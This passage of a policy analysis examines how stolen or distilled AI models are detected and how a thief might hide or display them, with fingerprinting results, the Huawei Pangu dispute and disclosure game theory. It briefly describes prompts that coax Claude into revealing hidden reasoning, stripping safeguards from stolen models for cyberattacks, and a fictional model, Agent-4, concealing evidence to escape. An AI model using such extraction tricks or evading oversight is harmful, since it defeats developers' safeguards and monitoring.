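Across 770 pairs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Four older methods detected only 7–19%, and the one by Nikolić and colleagues did best. Much of the difference came from formatting, because the investigators had prompted many of the original models in plain text but the suspect models in a chat format. When they used plain text for both, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. A published detection rate may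 therefore not hold for a commercial product whose hidden instructions and settings the investigator doesn't know. When the researchers varied such instructions and settings, Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs.

| Test | What the investigator needs from the suspect | Models tested | Share of related models or pairs found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 21 models of one design | 100% | Investigator sets the false-alarm rate |
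| Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | A public benchmark | 100% | 1% false alarms |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | More than 600 small models | 80–90% | 5–10% of positive findings wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues (Stemma) | Answers | 56 models | 87.8% | 1% false alarms |

Stemma's 1% false-alarm rate comes from tests on 672 unrelated pairs, about seven of which were false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate for honest developers with similar training data were 5%, a positive result in the opening example would raise the chance of theft to 48% instead of 82%. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing a developer based on a score alone.

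Both tests based on answers also assume that the suspect model's developer has not adapted it to evade them, though a thief would have good reason to do so. The Oxford team suggests private questions as a partial remedy, but a private test is itself a clandestine capability. The victim may have to reveal the questions to convince outsiders, and a thief that has seen them can prepare for them.

Sometimes one unusual skill is enough to raise suspicion about a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein cite the case of Llama3-V, which critics linked to another model, MiniCPM, partly because both could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. Few developers would have trained a model to read them, so the shared skill was much stronger evidence than a similar score on a general test.

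What a model says when asked its name is much weaker evidence of its origin. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT. By then the web contained many of ChatGPT's answers, and a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research showing that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

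### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

A dispute about a model's origin can remain open even when the weights of both models are public. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Four days later a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch but had expanded a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen 2.5 14B, into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

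Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so nobody needed to steal them. HonestAGI accused Huawei of plagiarism and of giving a false account of its model's training.

The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), examines the weights that govern how a model relates the words in a passage to one another. Each layer has four tables of these weights. The researchers measured how widely the numbers in each table vary, which gave four curves from the model's first layer to its last. They then calculated how closely two models' curves correlate, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

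Pangu and Qwen scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the four curves, averaging 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history and found that the curves had changed little in several that developers had openly adapted from others, including a mixture-of-experts model built from an older Qwen model.

Zhang (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, which gave the accusers another clue.

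Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab called the model the first large one built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

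That explanation could account for the copyright notice, because a developer can reuse Alibaba's program for running a model without using the weights that Alibaba trained. The notice showed that Huawei's engineers had worked with Qwen's code, and they did not dispute this.

The correlation is better evidence, but 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems. Any two smooth curves that rise together will correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 correlate at 0.98. Yoon and colleagues assume that their curves are fairly smooth when they compare models with different numbers of layers. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how rarely unrelated models score this high, and twelve models are a small sample for judging that. Scores within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

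Later work supports the method in general. When Zhang and Goldstein ran it on their benchmark, it found 99.2% of the related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But at that rate, someone who compares a new model with 100 unrelated ones should expect about one false match. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of "unclear origin".

The accusers did little to establish their credibility. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder. TMTPost reported that its author was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the paper lists six names and no institution. Their credibility matters less than it would if the accusation could not be checked, because anyone with the two sets of weights can repeat the calculation.

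The two models are unusually alike by one measure, but the dispute did not establish why. A developer in Huawei's position could answer such a charge more convincingly by releasing copies of the model saved early in training. Outsiders could then check whether it had started from random weights or from someone else's.

The reputation of Huawei's Ascend chips was also at stake. If Huawei had started from Qwen, Pangu would be much weaker evidence that the chips can support the training of a large model from scratch. Yoon and colleagues suggest that pressure to show off the chips may have tempted Huawei to take a shortcut. This motive is speculative, but it explains why a company might misstate its model's origin when it could have adapted another model openly.

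### Distillation and the traces it leaves

Comparing weights does not expose distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it starts from its own random weights, however much it has learned from another model's answers. But if the distiller gets those answers by querying the victim's model directly, the victim has a record of the queries. The main evidence of distillation therefore comes from how the holder acquired the capability, and the victim can find that evidence even if the holder never shows anyone the distilled model.

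In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. According to CNN, Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so seeing the scale of the campaign would require looking at the accounts together.

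On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They accused several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies said Chinese developers reached the models through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which helped them get around geographic restrictions, safeguards and terms of use.

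Anthropic explained in a report that month how it had recognised such activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Many prompts were plainly designed to make Claude reproduce its hidden reasoning, some under the pretence of a debugging session. Some users asked advanced models to assess other models' answers and guess at the reasoning behind them. Others put their own customers' questions to Claude and compared the answers. Anthropic banned accounts, blocked the network addresses of particular organisations, and made its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. OpenAI's mixed test results suggest that summaries may reduce what a distiller learns without preventing distillation.

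Developers have more trouble detecting distillers that never query the model themselves. Some companies buy records of conversations from other services whose customers used Claude or ChatGPT legitimately, so the developer's records show only ordinary users. Anthropic's figures therefore probably reflect the distillers it could detect more than distillation as a whole. Historians studying stolen weapons face the same difficulty.

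The Chinese government rejected the September accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American campaign against "so-called 'distillation'" a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and strength in science, and told the United States not to make unfounded accusations. According to Tom's Hardware, China also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to hold back its development. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment and reported no answer from either.

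The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The American figures concern accounts and messages, while the quoted Chinese replies discuss the source of China's progress and do not explain the accounts. Beijing had answered the neutron bomb accusations in 1999 in much the same way.

The American claims also vary in strength. Anthropic can count exchanges from its own records, though outsiders cannot check the count or how it identified the laboratories. The agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Records of questions alone cannot establish that, because they don't show how good the resulting models would have been without the answers. Panofsky made the same objection to the claim that stolen secrets explained China's warheads.

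Companies outside China also train models on other developers' answers. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. An observer who finds traces of one model in another still has to find out whether the developer had permission to train on its answers.

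### Hiding the chips behind a model

A developer may want to hide the hardware behind a model as well as the data. In February 2026 Reuters reported that a US official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite American export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model. Huawei, by contrast, wanted everyone to know which chips it had used.

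The official predicted concealment, and no later release could easily prove the prediction wrong. Signs of American chips would make the charge look true, but finding none could mean either that DeepSeek had removed them or that they had never been there. Evidence from elsewhere, such as shipping records or pictures of a data centre, would be more useful. The calcium shipments to the Soviet uranium plant were evidence of this kind.

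### Stolen cyber tools

Cyber weapons resemble model weights more than bombs do, because a thief can copy them exactly while the owner keeps the original. In February 2021 the security company Check Point reported that APT31, a Chinese hacking group, had for years used a copy of an American tool that exploited a flaw in Windows to gain full control of a computer. The Equation Group, which most researchers believe to be part of the NSA, built the original.

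According to Check Point, APT31 had the copy by 2014 and used it from at least 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, after the American defence company Lockheed Martin reported an attack. Even then, observers did not know the tool was a copy, so they took it for the Chinese group's own work and credited the group with the original developers' skill.

Check Point could correct the mistake because somebody else had published the original. In August 2016 an unknown group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing Equation Group tools online and offering others for sale. The news site The Intercept soon found evidence that the tools were real, because the files contained a 16-character string that also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual leaked by Edward Snowden. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released a large collection of tools for attacking Windows, including the one that APT31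 had copied. Check Point later compared the two versions and concluded that the American one had come first.

The two groups treated stolen tools in opposite ways. APT31 kept its copy secret and could go on using it until a defender caught an attack. The Shadow Brokers published theirs, which destroyed most of the tools' value for spying because companies could then study them and fix the flaws. Microsoft had already fixed several of the flaws a month before the April release. But many computers remained unprotected, and in May the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to spread around the world. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, so their motive is uncertain, but publishing the tools plainly brought them more attention than using them in secret would have.

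Check Point could not say how APT31 got its copy. The group may have captured the tool when the Americans used it against a Chinese target, or on another network the group was watching. It may also have broken into the Equation Group's own systems. Using a cyber weapon can give the enemy a copy, because the tool has to run on the target's computer. An AI developer can avoid this risk by selling answers from its model while keeping the weights on its own machines.

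The case also points to a risk that a thief of model weights cannot control. As long as the victim keeps the original private, outsiders have nothing to compare the thief's model with. But if another thief published the original weights, as the Shadow Brokers published the original tools, anyone could test the models already on the market against them. This could expose a holder that had shown its stolen model years earlier and passed every test at the time.

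## What a developer with stolen weights would choose to show

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any state or company holds stolen weights from a leading AI model, so we can only infer what such a holder would show. In September 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described AI assets, including weights, as "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft", CNN reported. But Cathedral, the start-up that broke into Anthropic's internal systems that autumn, did not reach the weights or the source code, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, so even a more careful thief could not be sure what its victim had noticed.

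### What a thief could do with the model

A thief can use a stolen model for its own research, breaking into computers, or military and intelligence work. The thief can also sell access to the model or publish the weights.

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he says he wrote hastily, sees real value in stealing a model before its developer releases it. He imagines OpenAI using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that stole this model could speed up its own research similarly and might overtake the leaders. Observers wouldn't see this directly. They might notice that the thief's later models improved unusually quickly, or that it had moved chips from customers to research, but both have innocent explanations. NSA, CISA and FBI's September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation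 Campaigns*, says distillation has made development times at Chinese companies much shorter. Observers could therefore attribute a sudden improvement in a Chinese model to distillation rather than stolen weights.

The thief can also train a new model on the stolen model's answers and hidden reasoning, generating as many as its chips allow. This is distillation without the queries to the victim's servers that can give it away, and comparing the two models' weights may not expose it either. The new model's answers might still resemble the original's, but observers would expect the same from a company that had distilled the victim's public model. They could therefore accuse the thief of distillation and miss the more serious theft of the weights.

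Banerjee thinks weights alone would show a thief the model's architecture, meaning the design of the network, but little else about how to do research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes weights from "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its insights are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. These insights are also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, and a thief with only the weights would have one result of this progress but not the means to continue it.

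In practice, weights and know-how are harder to separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee allows that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when prompted, though a reader of his post doubted that current models had been trained on such material. More importantly, Banerjee also says that a thief able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. The experts the RAND team consulted thought attackers at every skill level could quite feasibly obtain insights through people, for example from employees who talk too freely. Banerjee's conclusion therefore applies to the unusual case of a thief who has only the weights.

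A shortage of chips may limit the thief more than a shortage of ideas. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If a victim and a thief had chips in that proportion and used the same share of them to run the model, the victim could run 16 copies for every one of the thief's. The gap matters a great deal for research, where experiments also need chips, and for a public service with millions of users, but hardly at all for a task that needs a few hundred copies, such as searching one government's software for flaws. Better methods do the same work on fewer chips, so a thief with few chips has even more reason to steal methods as well.

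In cyber operations, the thief can first train away the safeguards that stop the model from helping with attacks. Observers see the attacks but can only sometimes tell what carried them out. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A thief that runs the model on its own machines should leave fewer clues, and an unusually skilful attack could also be the work of skilled people.

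The greater danger for the thief is that the victim learns which model was stolen. The victim can then run its own copy on important software, find many of the same flaws, and have them fixed before the thief exploits them. The owner of a stolen bomb design has no similar defense, because studying the design does not weaken the thief's bomb.

An intelligence agency could use the model to sort intercepted messages, and Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. Outsiders would see almost nothing unless an official talked. The thief would worry about whether it could trust the model. The United States allegedly fed Soviet spies false information about stealth aircraft, and a developer that expected theft could similarly train hidden behaviour into its model. The thief also could not ask the developer for help when something went wrong.

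Selling access to the model would be much more visible and, Banerjee argues, would earn little. A state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the scale. A thief with an unreleased model might briefly have the best product, but Banerjee expects the victim to release its own best model and win the customers back. His argument is weaker for a Chinese company, because American developers restrict access from China and the thief could sell to customers the victim does not serve. The company would still be short of chips, though, and the market is small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A company might sell the model anyway, to impress investors or keep up with domestic competitors, but then the victim could buy access and question the model.

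Publishing the weights takes few of the thief's chips, because users run the model on their own machines. Banerjee thinks activists who believe in open AI might publish stolen weights, but that states probably wouldn't, because public knowledge of the theft would hurt them diplomatically. Yet companies short of chips have a lot to gain from publishing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Chinese developers gave up revenue by sharing their weights but won trust, brand recognition and users around the world. A thief could hope for the same, and for some of the victim's business. But anyone could then get a copy to test, and the thief could never take the weights back.

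A thief could also sell the weights quietly to another government. Banerjee thinks some governments might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights are worth much if free models are only a couple of months behind. Each buyer could also leak the weights.

### How quickly the weights lose their value

Stolen weights are valuable only until the thief could get an equally good model without stealing. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A Chinese developer that stole a newly released American model would therefore lead other Chinese developers by about that long. If it stole an unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones, its lead would be more than nine months.

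The lead may be shorter in some skills. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 report by an American developer on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to the report, the model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. By then, anyone who had stolen Mythos Preview to build exploits would have had little advantage over someone who downloaded Zhipu's model for free. The comparison covers only one skill, and American developers have some interest in stressing how close their Chinese rivals are.

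A short life lowers V, the model's later value to the thief, and so lowers the gain B that a display must bring to satisfy the inequality B ≥ kV + (q − p)E. Suppose the model is worth 10 to the thief in its first month and loses a fixed share of its remaining value each month. V is then 10 divided by that share. The table uses the same invented values as before for the share of V lost to countermeasures (k = 0.3), the chance of exposure with and without a display (q = 0.5, p = 0.1), and the loss from exposure (E = 80).

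| Value lost each month | V | Loss to countermeasures | Added cost of exposure | Gain needed for display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| 25% | 40 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 32 | 38 |

A display that would bring a gain of 50 is worth making if the model loses 25% of its value each month, but not if it loses 10%. If the gain from display also shrinks by 25% a month, because better models make the stolen one less impressive, the thief has to act quickly. If it waited a month to be safe, the display would no longer be worth making, because it would bring only 37.5 while the gain needed would have fallen only to 41.

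A short useful life also favours using a stolen model early in cyber operations. Suppose the thief wants to make one large attack, after which defenders will know enough to make the model useless to it. Suppose also that each month brings an opportunity worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the model will stay useful for 24 months on average, Axelrod and Iliev's formula, without discounting, implies that the thief should wait for an opportunity worth at least 0.75, which comes about one month in four. If the model will last six months on average, the threshold falls to 0.54. If it will last three, the threshold is 0.38, and most months bring an opportunity worth at least that much.

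But the thief will soon want the next model as well, and a display could make it lose its access. That access is worth more when each model goes out of date sooner. Suppose this raises E from 80 to 110. In the middle row of the table, the gain needed to justify a display then rises from 44 to 56, so the display worth 50 is no longer enough. A thief that expects to steal again therefore has reason to keep quiet even about a model that is going out of date. If it has already lost its access, it has more reason to get what it can from the model at once.

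### The threat of sanctions

The US government has indicated what penalties a Chinese company might face if exposed. On 22 July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. CNN quoted the threat in September, alongside the agencies' advisory. On 17 November the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to it, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

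The threat concerns distillation and does not mention stolen weights. Stealing weights usually requires breaking into a company's computers or recruiting its staff, so the penalty would probably not be lighter than the one for distillation. If the two penalties were the same, a company that already expected to be punished for distillation would have little reason not to steal weights as well.

Sanctions also deter some companies more than others. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, so the United States can't threaten to put it there. A thief already on the list would have less to lose from exposure than a company that still trades freely, so it would have more reason to show what it had.

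### Four policies compared

A thief can keep the model secret, release something weaker and present it as its own progress, display the model openly, or claim more than the model can do. The total value of each policy is B + (1 − k)V, minus E times the chance of exposure. In the table below, V is 40, which is the figure for a model that loses a quarter of its value each month, and the other numbers are again invented. Exaggeration has a smaller B than open display because some observers will not believe the claim, and a larger k because those who believe it will prepare for a more capable model than the thief has.

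| Policy | B | k | Chance of exposure | Total if E = 20 | Total if E = 80 | Total if E = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 38 | 32 | 20 |
| Weaker release | 25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 56 | 41 | 11 |
| Open display | 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 68 | 38 | −22 |
| Claims beyond the model | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | −40 |

With these numbers, open display is best if the loss from exposure would be less than 68, a weaker release is best if it would be between 68 and 140, and secrecy is best if it would be more than 140. A longer useful life strengthens the case for secrecy. If V were 100, secrecy would be best whenever the loss from exposure was more than 100.

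Full secrecy suits a thief that has plenty of internal work for the model and hopes to steal the next one too. It fails if an employee talks, if the victim finds traces of the break-in, or if the thief's own work improves faster than anyone can explain. Secrecy is also harder for a company that has to show investors and customers a product than for an intelligence agency, which doesn't.

A thief can pass off a weaker release more easily than a year ago. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing its origin, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. A weakened model would also stand out less, since Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have recently released models with reduced offensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The thief mainly needs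 to stay close to what observers expect. Observers who expect Chinese models to be six months behind would see a release five months behind as good work, but would question one that matched the leading American model.

This policy fails if someone matches the released model to the original. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on a suspected copy. The thief might remove such a marker by distilling the stolen model into a new one, but the training would take chips it may not have.

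Open display suits a thief with little left to lose, because the theft is already public or because better models are about to appear. The reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, suggests how closely rivals examine a strong newcomer. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning from its models on a large scale, but confirmed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. The campaign allegedly began on 1 July, but the heavy use OpenAI described, up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, came after Kimi K3's release and so cannot have helped to train the released model.

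Even if nobody traces the model, a display loses its effect over time. The victim can respond with a better model, and the thief then needs a successor that it may not know how to train. A state that mainly wants to impress a rival could show only the model's results, as OpenAI did in mathematics, or stage a cyberattack on its own equipment.

Claiming more capability than the stolen model has does worse than open display in every column. To overtake open display, exaggeration would need a gain of more than 58 instead of 40. That could happen briefly, for example just before a company sells shares or during a crisis, when observers have to act before they can test the claims. A victim that knew which model the thief had could recognise the exaggeration, but to prove it publicly it would have to admit losing the model.

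A developer with stolen weights would be most tempted to exaggerate its own skill by claiming that its researchers trained the model, because testing the model's abilities cannot disprove this. The claim remains believable until the developer's next model is late or disappointing.

A company and its government may want different policies for the same model. Suppose the loss from exposure would be 80 for the company, mostly from sanctions and lost customers, and 200 for the government, which would lose its spies and face a diplomatic crisis. According to the table, the company should prefer a weaker release and the government should prefer secrecy. If state spies stole the weights, the government can probably insist on secrecy. It might also keep most of the engineers from learning where the model came from, as Beria did with the Soviet bomb.

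The company can also be more cautious than its government. In July 2026 Chinese officials defended distillation to American visitors as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, while Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what the limits are, according to The Straits Times. A government that wants national prestige may press the company to display its capability, even though the sanctions would fall mainly on the company.

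Beijing's proposed export rules have exposed a similar difference between the government's interests and developers' over models that nobody stole. The draft of 16 October 2026 would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for some of the most advanced models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it covers models with at least 2 trillion parameters and those among the world's top ten on certain measures. The government would gain control over a strategic technology, while developers could lose some of the openness that won them users abroad. Beijing does promise simpler procedures for open-source exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the restrictions would not apply to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese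 company with stolen weights would then have a lawful reason to sell access abroad while keeping the weights private, so that nobody could compare them with the original.

### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed public account of such a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which imagines the arrival of AI far more capable than people. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Its events are assumptions, not evidence, but they show how experienced forecasters thought a thief would behave.

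In the scenario, OpenBrain is the leading American company and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. In mid-2026 Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders consider whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. Using an insider's access, the thieves copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. A monitoring program detects the unusual transfer, and American officials soon recognise that a state was responsible.

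DeepCent uses Agent-2 to speed up its research. Washington already knows of the theft, so p and q are both 1 in the inequality, and displaying the model would not make exposure any more likely. But DeepCent is short of chips and needs them for more urgent work. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved much of its computing to a site with no outside connections. Six months after the theft, DeepCent is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. In the scenario, American companies together have seven times China's computing power at that point. If the real ratio is nearer to 16, a real thief would probably get even less out of the model.

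The thief shows more in a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which came out of a research training programme with help from the team behind *AI 2027*. China again steals Agent-2, without much subtlety, but this time DeepCent plans to release it as "Deep-1". The US government responds by sending military and intelligence staff to help guard the American companies, so the new name presumably deceives only customers and the public.

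In the same scenario, China steals Agent-4 in October 2027, and nobody in the United States notices because Agent-4 hides the evidence in order to escape. American intelligence soon sees that DeepCent has a vastly better model than it had two months before, but does not know why. The president responds by forcing OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to a competitor that he thinks can catch up with China. The theft itself brings no retaliation because nobody discovers it, but China's apparent capability still provokes a countermeasure.

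Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified their forecasts in a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches people across most tasks, but their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* argues that many of its dynamics would be similar in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves than on when it arrives. The thief's choice also depends more on the speed of progress than on the date. In both stories, research moves so fast that a two-month lead is valuable and a stolen model soon falls behind. If progress were slower, the model would keep its value for longer, so the thief could hide it and wait.

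A thief may also get more than one chance to steal weights. Banerjee mentions the possibility of only one chance, but he would not be surprised if attackers had many, because security is hard. A thief who can steal again has a source to protect, and so a stronger reason than DeepCent had to hide the first stolen model.

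## How a managed picture distorts a rival's estimates

Rivals see only what a thief chooses to show and what it fails to hide. They have to use this to estimate what the thief has and how fast it is improving, and to decide whether to respond.

### What silence tells an observer

Suppose everyone knows that a laboratory has finished a model whose score on some test could be anything from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The laboratory wants to look strong and can prove its score without effort or expense. If it stays silent, observers might guess 50. But any laboratory that scored above 50 would then publish, so a silent one must have scored less, and observers should guess 25. Laboratories that scored above 25 now have a reason to publish too. The argument repeats until only a laboratory that scored 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so observers can take silence as a sign of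 weakness.

Economists call this unravelling. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the argument to a 1980 paper by Grossman and Hart and separate 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. Unlike in cheap talk, the laboratory can prove what it says, so observers learn something even when it refuses to speak.

The result is weaker when disclosure harms the holder. If the laboratory loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, perhaps because rivals learn from what it publishes, it will stay silent with any score below 20. (The threshold is 20 because a laboratory with that score gets 10 either way, as 20 minus the loss if it publishes or as the average of 0 and 20 if it doesn't.) According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), such a loss prevents full disclosure only if some holders would do worse by disclosing than by letting observers assume the worst. A thief who discloses faces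 countermeasures and a greater risk of exposure, which can be harmful enough to keep even an excellent model hidden.

Unravelling also requires observers to know that the holder has something to disclose, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes. In Dye's 1985 model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, observers are unsure of this because the holder may have no evidence, and a holder that has some can pretend to have none.

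Suppose half of all laboratories haven't tested their models, and observers can't tell which ones. A laboratory that has tested its model and scored 30 can now keep quiet and be mistaken for an untested one, whose expected score is 50. In equilibrium, laboratories publish scores above about 41 and hide the rest, and observers value a silent laboratory's model at about 41. If 90% of laboratories had tested their models, the cut-off would fall to about 24, because observers would have more reason to suspect that a silent laboratory was hiding a low score.

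A secret theft resembles Dye's case because observers don't know whether a silent laboratory has anything to disclose. Laboratories that have stolen nothing are silent too. Dye's holder hides a poor result to look stronger, while the thief hides a good model to look weaker, but both rely on the silence of others who have nothing to disclose. A victim that discovers the theft will no longer be misled by the silence, though other observers may be.

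An honest laboratory would gain from proving that it has no hidden model, but it cannot easily do so. Even if it shows its public products, accounts and main data centre, a rival can still suspect that it keeps a stolen file on a disk elsewhere. Iraq faced a similar problem after it destroyed its weapons without proper records.

### What one ordinary release is worth

Observers learn so little from a rival's silence that they also look at what it releases. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has made a hidden jump in capability, by theft or otherwise. The rival then releases an ordinary model. The observer believes a rival with a hidden jump would release one 70% of the time, and a rival without a hidden jump 80%.

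Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have made a hidden jump, and 70 of those would release an ordinary model. Of the other 900, 720 would release one. The chance that a rival with an ordinary release has made a hidden jump is therefore 70 out of 790, or about 9%, barely below the 10% estimated before the release.

Suppose the observer also learns that the rival is using a lot of computing power for no known purpose, and that this is true of 60% of rivals that have made a jump and 10% of those that have not. Of the 70 rivals with a jump, 42 show this sign, as do 72 of the 720 without one. The chance of a hidden jump is now 42 out of 114, or about 37%. This justifies a closer look, but a hidden jump is still less likely than not.

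The calculation depends heavily on how often the sign has an innocent cause. If 30% of honest rivals had unexplained computing, perhaps to train an ordinary model they had not announced, the estimate would rise only to about 16%. If the observer looks for unexplained computing and finds none, the estimate falls to about 4%.

Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If two agencies report the unexplained computing and analysts treat the reports as independent, their estimate rises from 37% to about 78%. If both agencies relied on the same satellite picture, the second report should not have changed the estimate.

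### Mistaking a level for a speed

Observers can learn more from a stolen model about what its holder can do now than about how fast the holder is improving. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind the leader, and six months later it releases a stolen model that is only 3 months behind. The rival seems to have gained 9 months on the leader in half a year, and an observer who extends this trend will expect it to catch up in two more months.

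In fact the rival's own research has stayed 12 months behind the leader's. If the rival can't improve the stolen model and steals nothing else, the model falls another month behind the leader each month. After 9 months it is no better than what the rival can build itself.

| Months after the release | Rival's real position | Position if the trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months behind | 3 months behind |
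| 3 | 6 months behind | 1.5 months ahead |
| 6 | 9 months behind | 6 months ahead |
| 9 | 12 months behind | 10.5 months ahead |
| 12 | 12 months behind | 15 months ahead |

The rival's real lag depends on what it can do with the stolen model. If it can improve the model at half the leader's speed, the lag takes 18 months to grow back to 12 months. If it can match the leader's speed, the lag stays at 3 months. If it can't improve the model but uses it to make its own research 20% faster than the leader's, its own work catches up with the stolen model after 7.5 months, when both are 10.5 months behind the leader. An observer can begin to distinguish these cases only when the rival releases its next model.

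Concealment first leads observers to underestimate the rival. While the rival hides the stolen model, they think it is 12 months behind when it is really 3. When it reveals the model, they correct their estimate of its capability and may then overestimate how fast it is progressing.

Speed can also be borrowed without any theft. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in

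T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts.

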